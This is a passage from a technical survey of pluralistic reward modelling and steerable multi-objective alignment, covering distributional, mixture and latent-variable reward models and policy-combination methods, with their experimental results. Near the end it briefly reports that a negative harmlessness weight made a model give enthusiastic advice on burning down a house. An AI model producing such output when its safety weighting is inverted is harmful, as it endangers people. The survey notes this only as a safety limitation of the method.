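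Their mean-and-variance model trains on every annotator's label instead of the majority label. It treats a difference between the two scores of −0.5 to 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training moves the predicted share of each label toward its share among the annotators, and allows the two scores to be correlated.

Graded labels can distinguish people who are indifferent from people who disagree with each other. If the average difference is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.3, about 90 percent of the labels should be ties. If the standard deviation is 3, only 13 percent should be ties, and 62 percent should be significant preferences, half in each direction. The fixed cutoffs also prevent the model from rescaling all its scores. But the method assumes that everyone means the same thing by "slightly". It also can't distinguish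 a lasting taste from a passing one, because nobody labels a pair twice.

A second model predicts the share of annotators who would give a response each score from 1 to 5. A response counts as contested if both 1 and 5 are likely. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the models predicted individual annotators' choices and identified pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured the identification of contested pairs by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random pair on which annotators agreed, so 0.5 is chance. For Bradley-Terry models, they used a small reward difference as the sign of disagreement.

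| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, original loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, graded labels | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The Bradley-Terry model was slightly worse than chance at finding contested pairs, even though it trained on every label. The original loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues did slightly better than chance but predicted choices poorly. It had done much better on HH-RLHF, so its performance evidently depends on the data or the details of training. Graded labels improved both measures, but even at the best AUROC, 0.648, the model ranks an uncontested pair above a contested one about 35 percent of the time. That is too unreliable for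 decisions about single pairs, though it could help a developer choose which pairs to send to more annotators.

Zhang and colleagues used the score-predicting model in this way on WildBench, a benchmark in which one language model grades the answers of others. Of the 50 prompts the model ranked as most divisive, 21 involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were open to several interpretations. The benchmark's grader preferred the compliant answer in all 21 cases. It is hard to say how much the ranking helped to find such prompts without a similar reading of randomly chosen ones.

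*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) also starts from graded scores. Its model predicts 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and truthfulness. For the 0.10 quantile, for example, the loss is 0.9 for each point by which a prediction is too high and 0.1 for each point by which it is too low. The average loss is lowest when 10 percent of scores fall below the prediction. A second network computes a weight for each attribute from the prompt and averages the attributes' quantiles with those weights.

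On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the quantile model reached 91.2. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts a single value for each attribute, reached 90.8, and the Bradley-Terry model whose internal features Dorka reused reached 83.6. Most of the gain over Bradley-Terry therefore came with the attribute scores, and the benchmark doesn't test the predicted spread. Dorka also trained one policy on the average reward and another on a risk-averse reward that gave extra weight to low scores. The risk-averse policy scored higher at the low quantiles and similarly on average, but the same quantile model supplied both the training reward and the evaluation.

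These quantiles probably do not represent disagreement between people. Dorka leaves training on annotators' conflicting labels to future work, so variation in the scores could come from any difference between responses that the model's features do not capture. Averaging quantiles can also hide a conflict between attributes. If a response's helpfulness scores all lie near 0.9 and its harmlessness scores near 0.1, equal weights put every combined quantile near 0.5. The model then predicts a narrow spread, whereas a mixture of the two distributions would have peaks near 0.1 and 0.9.

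### Matching the votes with several reward models

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of weighted reward models to reproduce the votes, without trying to recover the true spread. If 70 percent of annotators prefer A to B, reward models with a total weight of 0.7 should score A higher. They call this pairwise calibration and measure failures by the squared difference between the share of annotators who prefer A and the total weight of the models that score it higher.

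They acknowledge that infinitely many populations fit the same votes. Suppose the votes split evenly on every pair among A, B and C. Half of the people might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that B is nobody's first choice. Or all six possible rankings might be equally common, so that B is the first choice of a third of the people. A calibrated set of reward models could represent either population.

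A small set of reward models can closely approximate the vote shares. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators in k reward models, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, that is at most 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points. Since nobody can observe those preferences in full, Halpern and colleagues fit the first reward model to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, readjusting the weights after every addition.

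They tested sets of up to eight models on a dataset of Reddit summaries, MultiPref, HelpSteer2, and PersonalLLM, whose votes come from reward models instead of people. Sets of two to four models often had a lower error than any single deterministic reward model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six models.

That is easy to beat, because a deterministic model counts as giving all its votes to one response. If three of four annotators choose A, its squared error is at least 0.0625, while two opposed models with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 have no error. But a single Bradley-Terry model that predicts a probability of 0.75 has no error either, and Halpern and colleagues didn't compare their sets with one trained on vote shares. Unlike such a model, the set provides several different rewards, each of which could be used to train a separate policy. When the reward models ranked 100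 responses to each of 50 new prompts, their rankings differed, but this doesn't establish that any of them matches a real person's tastes.

More votes per pair would make the target more accurate but wouldn't remove the ambiguity. With four annotators and an evenly divided population, the votes split two to two only 37.5 percent of the time, and even a perfectly calibrated set would have an average measured error of 0.0625. Halpern and colleagues prove that this noise adds the same expected amount to every set's error, so it doesn't favor the wrong set when there are enough pairs.

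### Anchor labels

In addition to comparisons, Fang and colleagues ask whether each response's score exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one, which amounts to labeling the response bad, normal or good. If a response's scores follow a normal distribution, the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds determine the distribution's mean and standard deviation.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response's score exceeds the lower threshold 69 percent of the time and the upper one 31 percent of the time, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 2. If the figures are 98 and 2 percent, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 0.5. The thresholds give scores a fixed level and unit, even across prompts, which comparisons do not.

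The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on four datasets and tested them on RewardBench. With MultiPref as the training data, accuracy was 71.7 percent for Bradley-Terry, 73.2 percent for a mean-and-variance model without anchors, and between 78.4 and 82.1 percent for the versions with anchors. With HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, the figures were 79.4, 78.7 and between 79.9 and 83.8 percent. Gains were less consistent on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where one anchored version trained on MultiPref scored 58.2 percent, compared with 59.3 percent for Bradley-Terry. When the researchers used the models to select the best of several responses, lower quantiles led to better selections, although another reward model judged the selections.

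These experiments don't show that anchors recover disagreement between people, because the anchor labels didn't come from people. An existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model gave each response a single score, which the researchers converted into the two labels. The proof requires the anchors and the comparisons to reflect the same underlying scores, but here the anchors came from a machine grader and the comparisons from a group of annotators. The higher accuracy might also come from the grader's knowledge, which the Bradley-Terry baseline did not receive. A direct test would be to ask several people the two threshold questions about each response, though this would still require assuming that they all mean the same thing by "good".

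## Tests with simulated groups: latent-variable and mixture reward models

A person's past choices are evidence of their tastes. Suppose there are two equally common types of user. The first type chooses a detailed answer over a concise one with probability 0.9, and the second with probability 0.2. A new user chooses detailed, detailed, concise. The first type would make these choices with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. By Bayes' rule, the user is of the first type with probability 0.081/(0.081 + 0.032), or about 0.72. The three choices therefore raise the probability that the user next chooses the detailed answer from 0.55 to 0.70.

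The calculation needs data that links each person's choices, and it assumes the developer already knows the types. In practice the developer has to learn the types from the choices, either as positions on a continuous scale or as a small number of groups. Most early tests of such methods used simulated users, because researchers then knew the right answer.

### Variational preference learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents a user's type with a latent variable z, a list of numbers. An encoder network takes several pairs that one user has labeled and outputs a normal distribution over z. The reward model takes both z and the response as input, so the same response can have different rewards for different users. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these rewards into choice probabilities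 as usual.

The encoder and the reward model learn together. For each comparison, the loss is

−log P(the user's choice, given z) + β × KL(the encoder's distribution over z, the prior)

where z is a random draw from the encoder's distribution. The first part is the ordinary penalty for predicting choices badly. The second part is a Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior, a single normal distribution for all users, and it limits how much z can reveal about any one of them. It also keeps users in a region from which the developer can later draw values of z. To train a personalized policy, the developer draws z from the prior, gives it to both the policy and the reward model, and rewards the policy accordingly. When a real user arrives, the encoder estimates z from a few answers, and no retraining is necessary.

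Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the learned rewards varied greatly with z. If a simulated user always chooses the same way, larger reward differences always fit slightly better, so the scale partly depends on when training stops. Users with large rewards can then dominate the training of a shared policy. To prevent this, the paper replaces each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that outcome to each outcome in a sample, which is in effect a Borda count for one user. If three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for one user and 0, 10 and 20 for another, the conversion changes the gaps between best and worst from 2 and 20 to 0.41 and 0.67.

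Because the encoder outputs a distribution, a developer can also choose the questions whose answers should reveal the most about z. In the opening example, one question about detailed versus concise answers gives about 0.40 bits of information about the user's type. A question gives only about 0.007 bits if one type picks a particular answer with probability 0.6 and the other picks it with probability 0.5. In a simulated control task, choosing questions by this measure gave the same performance with half as many questions.

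### Tests with robots and language models

The control tasks used between 2 and 100 simulated users. In a maze, each user wanted the robot to reach one of two goals (ten in a harder version) and preferred positions closer to that goal. A robot arm had to move a box to one of two places. A household robot had to put a bowl in one of five places, first for five users with different random rankings of the places and then for 100. Another robot tidied a kitchen for users who sorted objects either by function or by material.

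The pooled reward model averaged the two goals in the maze, so the robot went to the wrong place. In the bowl task, the pooled model followed the majority of users, who wanted the bowl on the desk. Policies trained with variational preference learning succeeded more often than the pooled ones in all these tasks, and in the maze they succeeded nearly as often as a policy given the true goals.

For language, Poddar and colleagues made two datasets. In Pets, GPT-4 wrote sentences about four animals. Both simulated users like birds most and rabbits least, but they rank dogs and cats in opposite orders. UltraFeedback-P starts from a public dataset with separate scores for each response's helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Each simulated user always chooses the response that scores higher on one of these attributes, and there are versions with two and four users. The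 table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Test | Pooled | Distributional (best result) | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, only cats against dogs, GPT-2 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| Pets, all pairs, GPT-2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users, GPT-2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback-P, four users, GPT-2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users, Llama-2 7B | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |

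The pooled score on the two-user test must be about 50 percent because the researchers removed every pair on which the users agreed or either was undecided. On the remaining pairs, any answer that ignores the user is right for one user and wrong for the other. These were about 4,000 of the original 64,000 pairs, so a gain of 25 points on them would add only about 1.6 points over the whole dataset if accuracy on the rest stayed the same.

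Identifying the user was also easy in this test. The encoder received eight answers to questions from a fixed pool, and the two users disagreed on every question. Most of the remaining errors therefore probably came from misjudging which response was more helpful or honest. When Poddar and colleagues trained on a single user who cared about honesty, both the pooled and the variational model reached about 77 percent, not much above the 74.8 percent in the table. The four-user test was harder, partly because some questions didn't distinguish between all the users.

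The variational model still beat the others when the researchers reversed 25 percent of the user's answers. This isn't surprising, since taking the majority of eight revealing answers would still identify the right user about 93 percent of the time. When they reversed half of the answers, which removes all the information, accuracy fell to that of the pooled model. The language tests covered only reward models, so they don't show whether a language model trained on these rewards would give its users better answers. Poddar and colleagues regard the lack of realistic data from diverse people as a key limitation.

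### Sorting users into groups

Researchers usually fit a mixture model, which has one reward function per group, with expectation-maximization. This algorithm uses the current reward functions to estimate which group each user belongs to, then refits each group's reward function to its members' choices. It repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

Suppose six users each make ten choices, and they choose the detailed answer 9, 9, 8, 3, 2 and 1 times. The procedure starts with two groups whose probabilities of choosing the detailed answer are 0.6 and 0.5. The first three users' choices are more likely under 0.6 and the others' under 0.5, so each group gets three users. Refitting each group's probability to its members' choices gives 0.87 and 0.20. The next round assigns everyone to the same groups, so the procedure stops. This version puts each user entirely in the more likely group.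 A softer version would count the user from the opening example as 72 percent a member of one group and 28 percent of the other.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use the all-or-nothing version to find the groups, then train one policy for everyone. At each training step, they find the group with the lowest average reward and update the policy to raise that group's reward. The result can depend on arbitrary constants in each group's reward function, as explained above. *MPO* (2025) also objects that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that combining several reward models with reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

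In their main test, GPT-4 simulated the annotators, who were divided into three pairs of groups with opposed instructions. In the first pair, one group chose responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other chose responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The second pair contrasted concise with informative responses, and the third contrasted friendly with unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 of them for training. Four rounds of expectation-maximization with two reward models assigned every user to the correct group.

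A pooled reward model did badly on the smaller group when the groups were unequal. With equal numbers of school-level and PhD-level users, it predicted 67 percent of the school-level users' choices and 70 percent of the PhD-level users' choices. With ten times as many school-level users as PhD-level users, the figures were 72 and 42 percent. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's instruction, preferred each trained policy's answers to those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B. Each pair of groups had its own policy.

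| Policy | School | PhD | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The clustering test used equal groups, so the middle row is the fairest comparison. All six differences favor MaxMin-RLHF, but five are below 3 points, and with 50 test prompts the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points. The advantage over the 10-to-1 policy is larger for the second group in each pair. But the experiment doesn't show that expectation-maximization would have found a group that small, and small groups need the method most.

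The clustering result shows that the algorithm can recover groups when they exist and the developer knows how many there are. But everyone in a group had the same instruction, so each group was more like one simulated person consulted 40 times than 40 different people. The test can't show that real people form such groups, and the algorithm would return groups even if they didn't. If the six users above had chosen the detailed answer 7, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 3 times, the same procedure would have split them into two groups with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.43, even though the differences between them are gradual.

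### Users between groups

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, allow for gradual differences. They start from the ideal-point model, an older idea from psychology in which each person has a favorite point in a space of features and prefers whichever option is closer to it. PAL learns a few prototype points that all users share. User i's ideal point is a weighted average of the K prototypes,

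aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢₖpₖ

with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The probability of choosing A over B grows with the squared distance from B to the ideal point minus the squared distance from A to it. A neural network learns the space in which these distances match people's judgments. In a second version of PAL, the prototypes change with the prompt.

Suppose one prototype has an ideal answer length of 100 words and another has an ideal of 500. A user with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 has an ideal length of 400 words and prefers 350 words to 550. A method that assigned this user entirely to the 500-word group would predict a preference for 550.

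Training adjusts the network, the prototypes and each user's weights together. For a new user, the developer keeps the network and prototypes fixed and fits only the weights, so a model with five prototypes has only four free numbers to learn. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish accuracy on new pairs for seen users from accuracy for unseen users. They report results competitive with strong baselines on comparisons of summaries, on the image dataset Pick-a-Pic, and on a partly synthetic dataset whose users come from Anthropic's collection of personas. They conclude that the rigid instructions used to collect current preference datasets remove much of the difference between people. The persona data is therefore the more relevant test of personalization, although the researchers built the differences between users into it.

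### Groups without user identifiers

A model can sometimes find groups in anonymous choices if it makes the right assumption about who is choosing. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulate two people who compare coffees at different temperatures, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. The data don't record who made each choice. A model that assumes one annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes.

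The researchers then changed the assumption about how the choices arose. Their second model treats each choice as coming from the first annotator with probability w and from the second with probability 1 − w:

P(A beats B) = w × P₁(A beats B) + (1 − w) × P₂(A beats B)

The model was initialized as two copies of the same model, with a little random noise added to one or both because identical copies would have learned the same thing. It recovered both people's tastes without any identifiers, which agrees with the theorem that anonymous pairs almost always identify two Bradley-Terry groups.

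The two-annotator method that had worked for coffee failed on language. Dumoulin and colleagues trained one small language model on short sentences and another on long ones, and used them as annotators that preferred sentences like their own. The one-annotator method produced many medium-length sentences, similar to the lukewarm coffee in the earlier test. The two-annotator method also requires the developer to know the number of groups. Dumoulin and colleagues suggested a continuous latent variable as an alternative. Variational preference learning later used one, but it also had the advantage of data showing which choices came from the same user.

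*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also fits a mixture to anonymous choices, but lets the weight of each group depend on the prompt. A small network called a router uses the prompt to assign weights to several reward functions, or heads. A penalty discourages it from giving one head all the weight. In a second stage, the router is trained on a small number of comparisons that come with a description of what the user wants, such as scientific rigor or humor. If a head assigned probability p to the observed choice, the router's target for that head is the head's old weight times p^(1/τ), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. With τ = 1, this is the same use of Bayes' rule as in the opening example.

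The simulated users are criteria for rating responses, five from HelpSteer2 and nine from the RPR dataset. The researchers turned each criterion's ratings into binary choices, then mixed the choices for training. They removed training pairs on which all criteria agreed. The router received 50 examples with descriptions for each criterion. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Single reward | Fixed group weights | MiCRo |
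|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 78.3 |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9 | 78.4 | 82.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5 | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0 | 79.0 | 81.1 |

MiCRo's gain over a single reward is 16 points when the training data consist of conflicting RPR choices, and 1 point when they come from preference-700K, a large general dataset. A single reward trained on the general data did almost as well on RPR as MiCRo trained on RPR. Much of the 16-point gain therefore comes from conflict that the researchers had concentrated in the training data.

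Examples can also be more informative than a description. Shen and colleagues set the weights of MiCRo's heads using 16 labeled test examples for each criterion. Compared with the router, this raised accuracy from 82.2 to 89.7 percent on RPR, but only from 78.3 to 78.8 percent on HelpSteer2.

### Ignored latent variables and misleading groups

A model with a latent variable can learn to ignore it. In the Pets data, for example, the two users disagree on only one of the six kinds of pair. If they are equally common, knowing the user reduces the prediction loss on that pair from 0.69 to 0, which is an average reduction of 0.12 over all six. But a z that fully distinguishes two equally common users has a Kullback-Leibler penalty of at least 0.69. If each z is used to predict one comparison and β is 1, or any value above 1/6, the loss is lowest when the encoder gives everyone the same distribution.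 The model would then be a pooled model that takes more compute, and the failure would be easy to miss because overall accuracy would still be about 95 percent.

Poddar and colleagues avoided this by setting β to 0.0001 for Pets and to 0 for UltraFeedback-P. They also showed the model each comparison with four or eight different sets of answers from the same user, which they found essential with larger datasets. Their test with reversed answers is a useful check, because accuracy would not have changed if the model had ignored z. But when β is 0, nothing keeps the users' distributions close to the prior, so values of z drawn from the prior to train a policy may not correspond to any user. Training also doesn't push the encoder to output a wide distribution when the evidence is weak, so the distribution is a poor guide to what to ask next.

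Mixture models fail in a similar way when one group ends up with all the users or all the weight. MiCRo's penalty is one remedy, but it pushes the weights toward equality, which could be wrong if one group really is much larger.

The number of groups is also hard to choose. With too few, people with different tastes share a reward function, and with too many, each function has little data. Accuracy in predicting new choices by people outside the training data is a better guide than fit to the training data, because an extra group never makes the best possible training fit worse. Shen and colleagues found that performance was fairly stable once there were enough groups, so a larger number may be safer than a small one. But an extra group might also represent careless or malicious annotators. Shen and colleagues suggest testing each group's reward function on safety data and switching off any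 that favors harmful responses.

Groups may also reflect differences in topic rather than differences between people. Suppose everyone prefers short answers about code and long answers about medicine, but programmers ask mostly about code and doctors mostly about medicine. If the reward functions are too simple to learn this rule, expectation-maximization may put programmers in a "short" group and doctors in a "long" one. The model would then wrongly predict that a programmer with a medical question wants a short answer. MiCRo's router can learn the rule because its weights depend on the prompt. But its training data don't identify users, so its heads needn't correspond to lasting differences between people. Shen and colleagues leave the use of signals such as a user's behavior and past conversations to future work.

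The two-user UltraFeedback-P test avoided this confusion because both simulated users labeled the same pairs. Real users write their own prompts, so a developer would need to fit each person's type on some topics and test the predictions on others.

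## Tests with scored attributes: policies that can be steered at use

Instead of inferring a user's tastes from past choices, a developer can name the qualities on which people differ, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity and humor, and let each user decide how much each should count. A separate reward model scores responses on each quality. The user supplies one weight per quality, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. With M scores R₁, R₂ and so on, the goal is the policy with the highest average of

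w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_M R_M

usually minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *One Model for All* (2026) calls a model controllable if its behavior varies systematically with the preferences a user states, and contrasts this with alignment to one fixed preference.

### Pareto fronts and weighted sums

Raising one score often lowers another. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other available policy improves one score without sacrificing another. Suppose a developer has five policies with these average scores:

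| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 6.5 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

Every policy is on the front except E, which B beats on both scores. Equal weights select B. A weight of 0.8 on helpfulness selects A, and a weight of 0.2 selects C.

If every weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is always on the front, since a policy that was better on one score and no worse on the others would have a higher sum. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) points out that this can fail when a weight is 0. If humor has a weight of 0, two policies that differ only in humor tie, and training may return the less funny one.

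Some policies on the front, such as D, cannot be reached with any weighting. Yet a user who requires harmlessness of at least 6.5, and then wants as much helpfulness as possible, would choose D from these five. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) handles such requests by maximizing one main objective while enforcing minimum levels on the others.

The most direct way to serve different weightings of several goals is to train a separate policy for each weighting. With three goals and weights in steps of 0.1, that means 66 policies. Most researchers working on steerable policies look for a substitute that requires less training.

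### Averaging separately trained models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one policy per goal, all from the same starting model, and then take a weighted average of the policies' parameters. A user who puts weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on two goals gets a single model in which each parameter is 0.3 times the first policy's value plus 0.7 times the second's. This model runs at normal speed.

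It isn't obvious that averaging parameters should work, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues attribute their success to the shared starting model, which keeps the trained policies close together. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how averaging can fail when the policies are not close. Part of a language model multiplies two parameter matrices together, so reversing the sign of both leaves its output unchanged, but averaging the reversed matrices with the originals makes them cancel. When the researchers reversed these signs in the last two layers of one policy, the averaged model's rewards fell noticeably. They also prove that the best policy for a given weighting need not be among the averages.

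In their main language test, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to summarize news, with one reward model for completeness and another for factuality. They compared the averaged models with policies trained separately for many weightings of the two rewards, measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for separate training on news, and 1.176 and 1.186 on Reddit posts. Averaging the models from two training runs therefore did about as well as many separate runs, as measured by the same reward models used in training.

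*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied averaging to conflicting preferences. It used the three contrasts that later appeared in the MaxMin-RLHF test: school-level or PhD-level, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. Each simulated user had one preference from each pair, for eight possible combinations. The researchers trained six policies from Tulu-7B, one per preference, and averaged the three that matched each user. The main alternative, prompted training, trained one policy on all eight combinations, with the user's three preferences in the prompt. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared answers to 50 prompts on each of the user's preferences. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five, in percent.

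| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Crowdworkers as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| Imitating answers that GPT-4 selected | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| Prompted training | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| Averaged policies | 55.2 | 55.3 |

Averaging policies reduces the training needed to add a preference. To add "sassy" and "sarcastic" styles, Jang and colleagues trained two more policies, whereas they had to restart prompted training with 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred the averaged policies in 59 percent of the comparisons in which it picked a winner.

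### Combining policies during generation

A developer can also keep the single-goal policies separate and combine their probabilities as they write. The best way to do so follows from the formula behind DPO. If π₀ is the starting model and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy for goal i alone is

πᵢ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(Rᵢ(y)/β)

For the weighted reward, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp((w₁R₁(y) + w₂R₂(y))/β). Because the weights add up to 1, π₀ equals π₀ to the power w₁ times π₀ to the power w₂. The expression therefore splits into one factor per goal:

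π(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂

So the best policy is a weighted product of the single-goal policies, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. Computing it requires no reward models and no further training. The policies must share π₀ for the factors to recombine, and β for the weights to set how much each reward counts relative to the others. If the first policy had half the penalty strength of the second, its reward would count double.

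Suppose two possible responses have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under one policy and 0.3 and 0.7 under the other. With equal weights, the products are √(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.490 and √(0.2 × 0.7) = 0.374. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.57 and 0.43.

The formula applies to whole responses, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Shi and colleagues apply the product to each next token, which is only an approximation because it doesn't account for whether the policies will agree later. Suppose both policies open with "Yes" or "No" equally often. After "No", they continue identically. After "Yes", one policy chooses the first of two continuations 90 percent of the time, and the other chooses the second 90 percent of the time. Over whole responses, the products are 0.5 for "No" and 0.15 for each "Yes" response, so the probability of "Yes"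 should be 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Combining the policies token by token makes it 0.5. The exact calculation would require the probabilities of every possible continuation, which is infeasible for real text.

In their three-goal test, Shi and colleagues trained versions of Llama-2-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The same reward models supplied the training rewards and these scores:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor | Average |
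|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Trained for humor | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Combined during generation, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Averaged parameters, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Shi and colleagues describe the difference between 0.44 and 0.39 as a 12.8 percent improvement. But the zero point of a reward is arbitrary, so adding 1 to every score would shrink it to 3.6 percent. Combining during generation had a higher weighted score than averaging parameters in seven of ten weightings and a lower one in the other three.

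The policy trained only for humor has a higher average than either combined policy. For each of the ten weightings, a user who cared only about the weighted score would have done better with one of the single-goal policies than with either combined policy. This is consistent with the derivation, which maximizes reward minus a penalty for distance from the starting model, because the combined policy may stay closer to that model. Shi and colleagues could not measure that distance directly.

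Combining during generation also allows negative weights, which creates a safety problem. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the model gave enthusiastic advice on burning down a house. A provider that lets users set the weights would need to limit the range.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extends the product formula with a method called PRISM, which is unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name. PRISM learns one positive policy per reward and a single negative policy that favors responses that fail on any of the goals. It multiplies the positive policies as before and divides the product by a power of the negative one. The policies all use the same language model with different learned prefixes, and they run in parallel. With three rewards, a response took 2.12 seconds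 instead of 2.01, although computation grows with the number of rewards.

The gains on helpfulness and safety were small. On three sets of prompts, PRISM averaged 3.41, 3.65 and 5.61, while the best method that trained on combined rewards averaged 3.26, 3.53 and 5.57. Liang and colleagues tested steering on a different task, calling software tools. Raising the weight on any of three measures (correctness, correct formatting and length of reasoning) improved that measure. But in one example, when asked to buy cinema tickets, the model chose the purchase tool only when correctness had the largest weight. With the other two settings, it looked up show times.

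### Training one policy for every weighting

The alternative is to train a single policy that takes the user's settings as an input. In SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024), these settings are target scores. Developers score each training response, add the scores to the prompt, and train the model to reproduce the response. When the model is used, the prompt contains the scores the user wants. Lee and colleagues object that this requires knowing each reward's range in advance. Target scores also differ from weights in that a user can ask for the maximum on every quality even if no response achieves it. A developer who starts from weights needs a rule for turning them into attainable scores.

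Lee and colleagues put the weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reward the policy according to those weights. They found that training mostly on balanced weightings worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humor and helpfulness it produced a collapsed Pareto front, which training near the extremes restored. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps shifting training toward the weightings on which the current policy performs worst. In tests on dialogue and summarization, they report the best front on most tasks after 8.95 GPU-hours of training, less than half the GPU-hours of any competing method.

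*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) builds the user's weights into the model's parameters. Its method, LambdaMix, adds a low-rank adapter, a small trainable correction to a frozen model, for each goal. Each adapter's strength equals the user's weight for that goal. During training, the model with its weighted adapters generates a group of responses to a prompt, the reward models score them, and the same weights determine how much each score affects the update. This resembles averaging separate policies, except that the adapters are trained together under many mixtures.

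The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B for helpfulness and harmlessness and tested 11 weightings of the two. Learned reward models again scored the responses. Hypervolume here is the area of score combinations that a front dominates, so larger is better. Range is the difference between the highest and lowest average score across the weightings.

| | LambdaMix | Weights in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.874 | 0.776 |
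| Range of helpfulness scores | 1.93 | 0.30 |
| Range of harmlessness scores | 1.98 | 0.38 |
| Helpfulness at equal weights | 5.59 | 5.38 |
| Harmlessness at equal weights | 8.49 | 8.16 |

The ranges matter most to a user, because a control that barely changes the answers is of little use. The researchers also trained ten specialists, one for each of five fixed weightings with each of two training methods. With equal weights, LambdaMix beat all ten on both scores. One specialist from the stronger set scored 5.04 and 7.75. LambdaMix therefore improved on training a separate model for each weighting, the compute-intensive procedure that earlier methods had tried to approximate. On Olmo 3 7B, however, a method that routes between separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume.

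Karouzos and Aletras also ran their own version of PRISM, which had a lower hypervolume on Qwen3.5-9B than putting the weights in the prompt. They did not test MAESTRO, so the narrow ranges for prompted weights may partly reflect the weightings that model was trained on. LambdaMix needs no reward model during generation, whereas GenARM guides a frozen policy with separate reward models and PARM guides one with a single reward model that takes the preferences as input.

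### Choosing the weights, the qualities and the judges

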